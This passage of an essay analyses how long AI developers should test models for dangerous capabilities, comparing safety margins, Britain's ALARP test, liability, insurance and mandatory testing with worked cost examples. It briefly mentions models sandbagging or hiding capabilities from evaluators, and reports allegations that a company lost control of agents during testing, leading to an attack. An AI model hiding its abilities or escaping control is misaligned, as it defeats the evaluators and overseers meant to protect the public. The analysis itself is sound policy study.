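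Combining several margins makes the implied value even harder to see. Suppose a company sets a separate 95% margin for each of the three uncertainties in the EU code, and that these are independent and log-normal, with a median of 1x and a log standard deviation of 1. Each margin is 5.2x, and multiplying the three gives 139x. But all three uncertainties are unlikely to be that high at once, so a 95% margin for the total is only 17x. The company thinks it is accepting a 5% risk when it is accepting about 0.2%, and it will restrict many models needlessly.

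A single margin also suits some dangers better than others. The best margin is 16x when the potential loss is $1 billion and 39x when it is $10 billion. A model 20x short of the threshold has a 2.9% chance of having enough headroom to cross it. If the developer uses the 16x margin when $10 billion is at stake, it clears this model, and its expected loss is about $240 million higher than if it had restricted it. If it uses the 39x margin when only $1 billion is at stake, it restricts the model at an extra expected cost of about $21 million. A regulator that uses one margin for every danger should therefore choose a large one.

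Margins go out of date as elicitation improves. If new techniques raise the median headroom from 3x to 6x, the chance that headroom exceeds a 16x margin rises from 5% to about 17%.

A fixed margin can discourage elicitation. Suppose a model falls 20x short of the threshold on a quick test, but only 12x short on a thorough one that uncovers more ability. With a 16x margin, the developer can clear the model after the quick test but has to restrict it after the thorough one. Yet the thorough test has already revealed some of the headroom that the margin was meant to cover. If the remaining headroom has a median of 1.5x and a log standard deviation of 0.7, a margin of 4.7x would be enough. Explicit optimization gives the developer credit for the extra work, because p falls as the search fails to find the dangerous capability.

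### Why companies and regulators might still want one

An auditor can check a margin with the test result, the allowance and the threshold, but checking an explicit optimization requires p, L, B, c and the detection rate, and a company that wants to release a model can dispute all of them. For the model 20x short of the threshold, changing the log standard deviation from 1.5 to 1 lowers p from 10.3% to 2.9%. With $1 billion at stake, that change alone is enough to clear the model.

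Making a release depend on an estimate can also distort the estimate. Anthropic's teams informally estimated a 30% chance that three more months of better elicitation would take Claude 3 past a warning line for autonomous abilities. One forecaster argued against tying a pause to such figures, partly because this would distort them. The warning lines already included a buffer, and the forecasts were more useful for deciding which tests and elicitation research to work on next.

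A fixed safety margin is hard to argue down only if someone other than the company has to approve changes to it. Otherwise, the company can change the margin when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic abandoned its numerical buffer after 13 months, and Google can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, though both have reasonable explanations.

### The engineering debate

Engineers traditionally applied a safety factor to the greatest load they expected a structure to bear. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) compares this practice with probabilistic risk assessment, which has increasingly replaced it.

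*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for completely replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure. Loads and strengths both vary, so the ratio between them has a distribution, and a single safety factor gives only one point on it, such as the average. The same criticism applies to a 31x margin, which leaves a 1% chance that the headroom exceeds the margin if the log standard deviation is 1, and a 6% chance if it is 1.5.

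European codes rely on partial safety factors, which are separate allowances for uncertainties such as those in loads and materials. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much emphasis on these factors disguises the real risk, because gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public. Neither fixed margins nor explicit optimization handles such errors well. In AI testing, a gross error might be a broken test environment or a failure to notice that a model is sandbagging. A model that hides its abilities well enough to score 100x below the threshold will pass even with a 66x margin.

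Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both probabilistic assessment and safety factors. Probabilistic assessment is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but in most applications uncertainty is too great for it to give an objective probability of failure or value of the damage. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. By analogy, AI developers could use probabilities when choosing between elicitation methods, and a safety margin when deciding whether to clear a model.

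The analogy is weaker for choosing the size of the margin. The civil engineer Galambos notes that safety factors evolved from past successes and failures as well as from research on how structures behave. AI developers have no comparable record of release decisions that later proved right or wrong, and they can't wait for catastrophes to provide one. They can use a margin without agreeing on probabilities, but they are guessing at its size unless they have either a track record or a distribution of headroom.

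### Setting margins by periodic optimization

Building codes can combine the two methods. Specialists choose partial safety factors that should give a representative range of structures the required reliability, and ordinary designers then apply them. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes such simplified rules as daily practice, even though the underlying theory is fully probabilistic.

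An AI regulator or standards body could do something similar. It would update the distribution of headroom, choose k, and publish a table of margins, perhaps every six months. The table below uses the figures from the earlier examples.

| Elicitation before release | Margin for a $1 billion loss | Margin for a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 16x | 39x |
| Thorough | 4.7x | 9.1x |

Under this table, developers have a reason to elicit thoroughly. When $10 billion is at stake, a developer has to restrict a model that tested 20x short after quick elicitation, but can clear it if thorough elicitation then puts it 12x short. An auditor would have to confirm that the elicitation was thorough, perhaps by following METR's procedure of reading the transcripts and classifying the failures.

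The regulator would still have to choose the cost of a miss. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* warns that two probabilistic codes with roughly equal justification can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude, so a code based on decision theory has to specify which cost to use. The costs implied by AI margins can vary in the same way. If restricting a model costs $50 million, a 66x margin implies that a miss costs $50 billion when the log standard deviation is 1, but only about $2.5 billion when it is 1.5. The regulator should therefore publish the distribution and the assumed cost of a miss along with the margin, so that critics can challenge the value judgment directly.

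Six months may also be too long to wait if someone discovers a much better scaffold. The regulator could revise the table early whenever a new technique produces a gain larger than a published margin. The margin would still stay fixed during an ordinary release decision.

Gross errors need a separate check. Vrouwenvelder points out that structural engineers use quality assurance and robust design alongside reliability calculations. For AI, the regulator could require testers to find planted capabilities before they may use the table, because a team that can't find them has no reliable measurement to add a margin to.

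## The British legal test of gross disproportion

British safety law mostly requires anyone who creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth, rather than setting a fixed margin. Lawyers and engineers call this the duty to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test is similar in form to the stopping rules above but gives extra weight to safety. Some researchers want to apply it to AI.

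### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a mine. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every road that miners travelled along. An owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable".

Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it, and could refuse the precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count. The judgment, as quoted in Bampton (2025), also required the owner to make this calculation before the accident. A developer under such a duty couldn't wait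 until it had missed a dangerous capability and then work out why more testing would have been too expensive.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes its general duties "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces it, treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

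### Three bands of risk and a factor of ten

The Health and Safety Executive's 1988 framework sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A cost-benefit analysis can't justify an unacceptable risk. A tolerable risk has to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Once a risk is broadly acceptable, the nuclear regulator normally stops asking for improvements, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the British government. But the law still requires a company to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

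Analysts quantify "gross" with a disproportion factor, the largest ratio of cost to benefit at which a precaution is still compulsory. The courts have never set one, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE traces its rules of thumb to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factors in that submission were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

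HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283, using 2003 values for deaths and injuries. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to 10 times that amount, or about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, UKOPA (2006), describe the factor as rarely above about 30. The Taskforce found that in nuclear practice the factor is 10 at the upper benchmark for risk and falls to 1 at the lower one.

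A factor of 10 is therefore a regulator's convention for serious risks, and a court could reject it.

### Disputes over the word "gross"

The European Commission challenged the British approach in 2005 because the EU's directive on workplace safety doesn't contain the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". It lost in June 2007. According to *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the European Court of Justice reasoned that the directive imposes a general duty of safety but doesn't make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission hadn't shown that the British defence conflicted with the directive. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, pointed out that the Commission had failed to make a clear, evidence-based argument, so the matter might not be over. The judgment left the words "reasonably practicable" in place without settling how large a disproportion has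 to be.

In a 2011 Supreme Court case, *Baker v Quantum*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The Taskforce reports that lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. It found the case law inconsistent, noted that other countries don't use the test, and recommended legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the recommendation on behalf of a law firm that had proposed almost the same wording.

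The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted the recommendations in principle but made a slightly different promise, to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. Work on the wider reforms is behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports a think tank's finding that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by September.

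Critics of the reforms think the old caution had a purpose. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* warns that treating caution as inefficiency could shift the baseline for judging proportionality. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is downplaying safety risks.

### The test as a stopping rule

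Suppose the duty applied to a developer that wants to clear a model. Another month of elicitation is then a precaution, because it might expose a capability that would otherwise cause the loss L. If g is the disproportion factor, the developer must continue while

p(t) · a(t) · (gL − B) > c.

The factor g multiplies L but not B, because B is a cost to the developer, not a harm to others. Apart from that small adjustment, the developer may stop testing once it costs more than g times the loss it is expected to avert. Restricting the model is also a precaution, so the developer may refuse to do it only if B is greater than g·p(t)·L. The clearing threshold therefore falls to B/(gL).

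A factor of 10 therefore has the same effect as raising the loss from $1 billion to $10 billion. The table uses the same known and uncertain detection rates as before, both with a mean of 1 per month.

| Disproportion factor | Clearing threshold | Known rate: months to stop | Uncertain rate: months to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit) | 5% | 7.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 8.1 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9.3 | 43 |
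| 30 | 0.17% | 10.4 | 62 |

A factor of 10, like any tenfold rise in the loss, adds about 2.3/a months when the rate a is known and about two years when it is uncertain. The meaning of "gross" therefore matters a great deal only to a developer that doesn't know how good its methods are.

After eight failed months, the developer with the known rate faces a 0.0037% probability of danger. A ninth month would expose 63% of the capabilities that remain hidden, averting an expected loss of about $24,000 at a cost of $100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the ninth month, but the developer must do it, because a cost about four times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate at a factor of 10. After ten failed months, an eleventh would avert an expected loss of only about $3,200. Its cost is 31 times the benefit, so the developer may refuse.

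The tenth month costs 11.5 times its benefit, which is just over the limit. HSE warns that some inputs can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this is not compelling unless the inputs were already cautious. On that basis, the developer should do the tenth month and can then stop. But a margin of 3 is far too narrow for errors in the detection rate, because the rate appears in an exponent. If the true rate is 0.5 instead of 1, the eleventh month would avert about $290,000 and be worth doing even without a disproportion factor.

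If the disproportion factor g falls along with the risk, as in nuclear practice, it could have no effect on when the developer stops. If g starts at 10 but has fallen to 1 by the time p(t) is 0.01%, the developer stops after 7.0 months, as it would under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the stopping time depends on the value of g at the end of the search. HSE also wants the judgment to reflect accidents that kill many people at once, which is a reason to keep g high for a catastrophic capability even when its probability is small.

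### When testing can't settle it

The factor can also force a developer to restrict a model. In the earlier case where 10% of capable models would pass every available test, p(t) stays above 1.1%, so clearing the model has an expected loss of about $11 million. Restricting it costs about 4.5 times as much, so the developer clears the model under ordinary cost-benefit analysis but has to restrict it at a factor of 10.

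Taken literally, HSE's guidance might require restriction before any testing. HSE says a company should choose the option that leaves the least risk, among those whose costs are not grossly disproportionate. At p = 10%, restricting at once costs $50 million and averts $100 million, so its cost is clearly not grossly disproportionate, and no testing plan leaves less risk.

This would be a strange result, and it depends on the starting point. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation, but for a plant still under construction it starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If the starting point is seven months of testing, restricting at once costs about $44 million more and averts less than $100,000 of further expected loss. The extra cost is more than 400 times the benefit, so the developer may test first. A regulator that applied the test to AI would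 have to specify the starting point.

### What the developer would have to prove

Under ALARP, a company must take a precaution unless it can show why it shouldn't. For elicitation, this means a developer can't stop testing merely because nobody has proved that more would help. To stop, it needs evidence, particularly for its detection rate.

With a factor of 10, a developer that can show its detection rate is 2 per month may stop after 5.0 months, while one that can show only that the rate is at least 0.2 has to continue for about 39 months. Good evidence from planted capabilities would therefore save more than $3 million in testing at the example's prices. This is probably the most attractive feature of the legal test, because the developer is best placed to measure the detection rate and would have the strongest reason to do so.

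The duty covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, so a developer might escape blame for harm from a technique that nobody could have anticipated. But people have found better scaffolds so often that a developer can foresee another one, even if its design isn't foreseeable.

HSE also restricts which costs a company can count. It ignores whether the company can afford the precaution, so a start-up and a large company would face the same standard. If a precaution only defers production, HSE counts mainly the lost interest. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost $5 million a month, and at a factor of 10 the developer could stop testing after 5.4 months. If the developer would recover those sales a year later and interest is 6%, the delay costs only $300,000 a month, and the developer has to test for 7.9 months. HSE's rule is meant for cases like oil that stays in the field while engineers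 work on the platform. A developer whose rivals will soon overtake its model may lose those sales for good, so it would have a reasonable case for using the $5 million figure.

The test excludes losses to anyone other than the duty-holder, such as the public's loss when a useful model is released late. The Taskforce's proposed test would change this by taking into account whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

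### Counting caution twice

HSE gives several reasons for the bias towards safety, including that larger risks deserve more spending, that society dislikes accidents that kill many people at once, and that the bias partly compensates for imprecise estimates. These are sensible, but an analyst may already have allowed for them elsewhere. In its own checklist, HSE asks for cautious inputs and doubles the value of preventing a death if the cause is cancer, then applies the disproportion factor to the doubled value.

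Suppose a developer uses a p of 20% to be safe, although its best estimate is 10%, and doubles L to $2 billion because people dread this kind of harm. It then applies a factor of 10. The cautious inputs lengthen the search from 9.3 months to 10.8 at the known rate, and from 43 months to about 72 at the uncertain rate. A regulator could avoid this by requiring best estimates for p and L and putting all the caution into g, where outsiders can see it.

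Some of the factor might still be justified after that, because the company chooses the inputs and wants a particular answer, and a regulator may reasonably discount its figures. But a fixed multiple is a crude correction for bias. It adds only 2.3 months when the rate is known to be 1, while a developer can save more than four months by falsely claiming a rate of 2.

### Proposals to use ALARP for AI

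*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the most direct proposal for applying this test to frontier AI. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators have asked for safety cases since the 1960s, and AI companies have recently adopted them. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity of the risk seem infinite. To address this, they propose ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which lets a company deploy a system once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

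The gross disproportion test doesn't solve the problem of infinite losses, because ten times an infinite loss is still infinite. The developer would still need a cap on the loss or a probability low enough to ignore.

Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about what a safety case should contain. They complain that AI safety cases treat a model as safe because its developer couldn't find a problem before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. On this view, elicitation is one precaution among many, and a developer shouldn't spend another $100,000 on an eleventh month of testing if using the money to remove dangerous material from the training data would reduce the risk more.

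Two other works support ALARP for AI more broadly. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) favours it over the draft law's requirement that companies reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper argues that, in practice, this requirement would make the level of risk society bears depend on a vague "state of the art". *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes using ALARP to judge neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. Its definition omits "gross" and requires risk reductions only until their cost is "disproportionate", which amounts to a disproportion factor close to 1.

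The main objections concern new technology in general. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ALARP can require more precautions when a risk is already acceptable, but can also leave a risk well above the acceptable level if no practicable precaution would reduce it enough. The second problem arises in elicitation when a model can hide a capability from every test, because more testing is then useless and the law wouldn't require it. The developer's duty to consider restricting the model solves this problem only if someone has estimated how often models could hide a capability in this way.

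Attackers make the estimates even less reliable. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) points out that engineers may follow the ALARP process correctly and still badly underestimate a risk, because an intelligent adversary is looking for what they missed.

ALARP doesn't require numbers. HSE decides most cases by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice, and lets inspectors use judgment where the answer is clear. A cost-benefit analysis can't override good practice or make the case by itself. Relying on good practice works well for scaffolding and machine guards, where regulators, employers and unions have had decades to agree on what is adequate. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no comparable standards.

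METR's guidelines and AISI's protocol are possible starting points, but a good method can be out of date within months. A regulator also couldn't simply copy what the leading companies do. HSE warns that a practice may not be good enough even if everyone follows it, and that a high standard adopted by a few companies isn't compulsory until HSE has evaluated it.

Where a new technology has no established practice, HSE tells companies to follow existing practice as far as it applies and then consider what more they could do, with the presumption that they will do it. In elicitation there is always something more to try, so a company applying this presumption can't decide when to stop without at least a rough estimate of what the next attempt would find.

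The Taskforce found that nuclear companies often add precautions because doing so is easier than persuading the regulator that they are unnecessary. During the assessment of one reactor design, some inspectors treated a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B as good practice, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One suggested alternative needed a ramp in a structure 230 metres long. The regulator accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by requiring every developer to repeat an elicitation method that worked on one earlier model.

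## What the developer stands to lose and what society stands to lose

The stopping rules assume that whoever decides when to stop testing also bears the whole loss from a missed capability. An AI developer bears only part of it, because most of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic falls on people who have never dealt with the company. A developer that minimizes its own expected loss will therefore use a smaller L than society would, along with different values of B and c, and it can stop testing too early even if its calculations are correct.

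### Private and social figures

A rough formula for the developer's own loss from a miss is

private L = r + j · min(L, W),

where r is what it loses in customers and reputation, j is the chance that victims can hold it liable, and W is the most it can pay.

The limit W comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $100 million in assets loses the same $100 million whether it causes $1 billion of damage or $10 billion, so it takes only as much care as a $100 million accident would justify. The limit matters little to the largest AI companies when the damage is $1 billion, since Anthropic spends nearly ten times that on computing and infrastructure in a quarter, but it matters to all of them when the damage is $1 trillion.

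For a large company, j is probably the bigger gap. Victims would have to prove that this particular model made the difference, but the attacker may have used several models, left no records, and been able to carry out the attack without any model. Ignoring r, if victims have a 10% chance of proving this, a developer that could pay the full $1 billion expects to pay $100 million. If the damage were $10 billion and the developer had $2 billion, it would expect to pay $200 million, so a tenfold rise in the social loss would only double the developer's expected payment.

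B and c can be larger or smaller for society than for the developer. When a release is late, some customers buy a rival's model. The developer loses those sales, but the customers still get a model, so society loses much less. But users often value a model at more than they pay for it, and the developer ignores the difference. If restricting the model costs users another $30 million, the social B is $80 million and society's clearing threshold rises from 5% to 8%. A developer that fears a scandal and has few sales at stake could therefore restrict a model that society would rather have.

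Tests can also harm outsiders. In his November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The developer's private c and L both exclude that cost unless someone makes the developer pay it.

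### How early the developer stops

The table shows when a developer stops, depending on which losses it counts. B and c are unchanged, and the uncertain rate has the same gamma distribution as before.

| Loss the developer counts | Known rate: months to stop | Uncertain rate: months to stop |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (private) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| $1 billion | 7.0 | 18 |
| $10 billion | 9.3 | 43 |

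At the known rate, stopping after four months instead of seven costs society only about $1.4 million in expectation, because four failed months bring p down to 0.2%. If the social loss is $10 billion, the expected cost is about $17 million. At the uncertain rate, these costs rise to $4.5 million and $63 million. In that last case, p is still 0.76% when the developer stops, which is above society's 0.5% threshold, so the developer clears a model that society would restrict.

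The developer's threshold for clearing a model causes more harm than its early stopping. With a private loss of $100 million, that threshold, B/L, is 50%. If no useful test exists, this developer would clear a model at p = 10%, which society would restrict. So a blind spot in the tests makes this developer more likely to release a model, when it should make a developer more likely to restrict it.

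The cost of delay can lead a developer to skip testing altogether. Suppose waiting costs the developer $5 million a month, of which $4 million is sales that go to rivals. Society's c excludes those sales, so it is $1.1 million a month, and testing should last 4.6 months. The developer's c is $5.1 million a month. At p = 10%, the first month of testing would benefit the developer at a rate of only $5 million a month, so it clears the model without testing.

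The developer also won't test if its private loss from a miss is close to B. If the loss is $60 million, it would still test for 2.4 months, but at $51 million it wouldn't start. Below $50 million, restricting the model costs the developer more than a miss would, so it would release the model even after finding the capability, and elicitation is worth nothing to it.

Testing can have negative value for the developer. Good's theorem on free evidence assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the losses, but a court may punish a company more harshly for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous. Suppose releasing a dangerous model costs the developer $40 million if it didn't know about the capability and $200 million if it did. Clearing the model without testing has an expected cost of $4 million. With a free and perfect test, there is a 10% chance that the developer finds the capability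 and has to restrict the model at a cost of $50 million, so the expected cost is $5 million. The developer would pay up to $1 million to avoid the test, even though the test cuts society's expected loss from $100 million to $5 million. Penalties for knowing misconduct therefore need to be paired with a duty to investigate.

### Competition and testing time

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing comes from a news report. In the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests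 more efficient. A shorter test could be just as good if automation raised the detection rate enough, but the article doesn't provide enough information to tell whether it did.

There are better data on a different race, among biologists competing to publish the structures of proteins. Hill and Stein studied this field in *Race to the Bottom* because it has objective measures of quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was a cause. AI companies could respond differently because, unlike these biologists, they risk lawsuits over poor work.

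In August, by contrast, OpenAI paused some work on Astra while its rivals carried on. Nobody seems to have measured how much a rival's release shortens testing at AI companies. Companies could start by publishing the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, along with the tests they ran in that time.

### Making the developer pay

The remedies act on different parts of the calculation.

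| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Private L, for a developer that tests less than the law requires |
| Strict liability | Private L, however much the developer tests |
| Punitive damages | Private L, through larger payments after small incidents |
| Compulsory insurance | W, the most the developer can pay |
| Required minimum effort | The stopping time, and c if rivals must wait too |
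| Outside evaluators | The detection rate, and who decides when to stop |

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it took too little care. The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose: a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident times the loss. If the precaution is another month of elicitation, this is the stopping rule with the social loss in it, so a developer in the running example would be negligent if it stopped before seven months. (Britain's gross disproportion test tilts the same comparison towards safety.)

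Shavell pointed out a major advantage of a negligence rule. A developer that meets the standard escapes liability completely, so it may comply even if it couldn't pay for the whole loss. In the example, meeting the standard by testing for seven months has an expected cost to the developer of $5.63 million, including the cost of restricting the model if the capability turns up. For a developer with $400 million at stake, stopping early and risking damages would cost slightly more, so it complies. For a developer with $100 million at stake, stopping after four months has an expected cost of only $5.46 million, so it ignores the standard.

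It is hard for a court to work out how much testing was right. The court needs p and the detection rate, which the developer knows better than anyone, and it will be judging after a disaster that makes the danger seem obvious. A developer that has met the standard also has no reason to look for capabilities that the standard methods miss. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. Whether the override would stop a suit like California's, which rests on general business and nuisance law, would depend on the wording.

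Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm no matter how careful it was, so the court doesn't need to know how long the developer should have tested. If the developer expects to pay the full social loss, it will test for seven months out of self-interest, and it will also pay for new methods if they would prevent enough misses. But this depends on j and W. With $400 million at stake, the developer stops testing after six months under strict liability and seven under negligence.

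The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, takes this route in part (Targeted News Service, 2 December). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a liability regime that holds developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The obvious case is an agent that breaks into a stranger's network during a test. It is less clear that the phrase covers a criminal who deliberately uses a model to make a weapon, which is the kind of harm that most elicitation is meant to prevent.

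Other bills would change j. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that the CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for outsiders to sue an AI company. The AI LEAD Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, relies on product liability and includes a finding that such liability helps by "incentivizing safety". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. However, American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which involves much of the same calculation as negligence.

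AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* summarizes a Senate bill that would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability. The usual case for immunity is that developers will hold back useful models if they must pay for every harm while users keep most of the benefit. That would be a real loss, but immunity would reduce j to zero for any harm it covered. Only r would then keep a developer from reaching the $50 million point at which testing is worth nothing to it.

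### Disasters that no court could compensate

Neither kind of liability works for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to sue in. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running such a risk. The damages would reflect the disaster that might have happened.

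Suppose clearing a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster for which nobody could collect damages, and a 20% chance of causing a $50 million incident. Under ordinary damages, the developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it doesn't test. The uncollectable disaster adds $100 million to society's expected loss. To charge the developer for it, the court has to add $500 million to the damages for each small incident, since 20% of $500 million is $100 million. The developer's private L is then $110 million, so it tests for 4.2 months.

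Weil's proposal works only if smaller incidents come first and resemble the disaster. The court also has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a company with $200 million can't pay $500 million. The US Constitution limits punitive damages too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that they will seldom be valid at ten or more times the compensation, and here the ratio is exactly ten. The proposal is still the only form of liability here that covers the largest and least likely losses, and legislators could set different limits for it than those courts apply to ordinary cases.

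The July attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of incident Weil has in mind, because highly capable agents did only limited damage. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, California Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also seeks civil penalties, though not punitive damages, and bases the case on unfair competition and public nuisance. Penalties raise the developer's private loss, while having to give up profits reduces what it gains by hurrying.

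Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The legal exposure extends beyond one state. In August, the Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states that called OpenAI's failure to ensure its products are safe an imminent risk to the states.

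Since the harm in this case came from a test, the suit raises h, the damage that testing does, more directly than it raises L. A developer could respond by testing less, but in the example the effect is small. If a developer with a private L of $100 million had to pay $10 million for each month it tested a capable model, it would stop after 3.8 months instead of 4.0. It would gain far more by securing its test environment, which is what California wants. However, a developer that has to pay for accidents during testing but not for harm after release has a reason to skip the dangerous tests, so courts would do best to enforce liability for both.

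### Insurance

Requiring the developer to insure raises W, because the developer's assets no longer limit what victims can recover and the developer pays for the risk in advance through its premium. Suppose an insurer covers the full $1 billion and charges the expected loss. The premium is $2 million after four months of failed elicitation and about $105,000 after seven. The three extra months cost $300,000 and reduce the premium by about $1.9 million, so the developer chooses to run them.

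Insurance gives a developer reason to test only if the premium depends on the testing. If the insurer charges every developer the same, an insured developer has almost nothing left to lose from a miss and will test less than it did without insurance. To set the right premium, the insurer needs to know the detection rate before it sells the policy, so it has more reason than a court to demand evidence from planted capabilities. But it has little claims history to go on, and no insurer can cover a loss large enough to bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. The United States met that limit with nuclear power. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but the law caps their total liability, so above the cap society's loss again exceeds the operator's.

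### Requiring the tests

A regulator can also set a minimum testing time. This doesn't depend on the developer's assets or on anyone proving causation, so it works before the first disaster and for companies with no assets to lose. It also lowers c, because fewer customers leave for a rival during the tests if every company has to wait. In the earlier example, where losing customers to rivals accounted for $4 million of the $5 million monthly cost of delay, a developer with a private L of $100 million didn't test at all. If a common rule stopped that loss of customers, the same developer would choose to test for 1.6 months even if the rule required less.

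A regulator can count months of testing more easily than it can judge how well the testers used them. Seven months of half-hearted work at a detection rate of 0.5 is equivalent to only three and a half months at a rate of 1. A developer whose private loss is below B would also prefer to release the model even after finding the capability, so the rule must cover what happens after a discovery as well as how long to test.

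Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for rules of this kind. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. If testers spent that wait on elicitation at a rate of 1 per month, p would fall from 10% to between 1.5% and 0.55%. That is low enough to clear a model if a miss would cost $1 billion, but not quite low enough if it would cost $10 billion.

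David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The worry has some basis, because a company with billions in revenue can absorb a few months of compulsory testing far more easily than a start-up. It is weaker where the rule applies only to the most powerful models, which start-ups seldom build.

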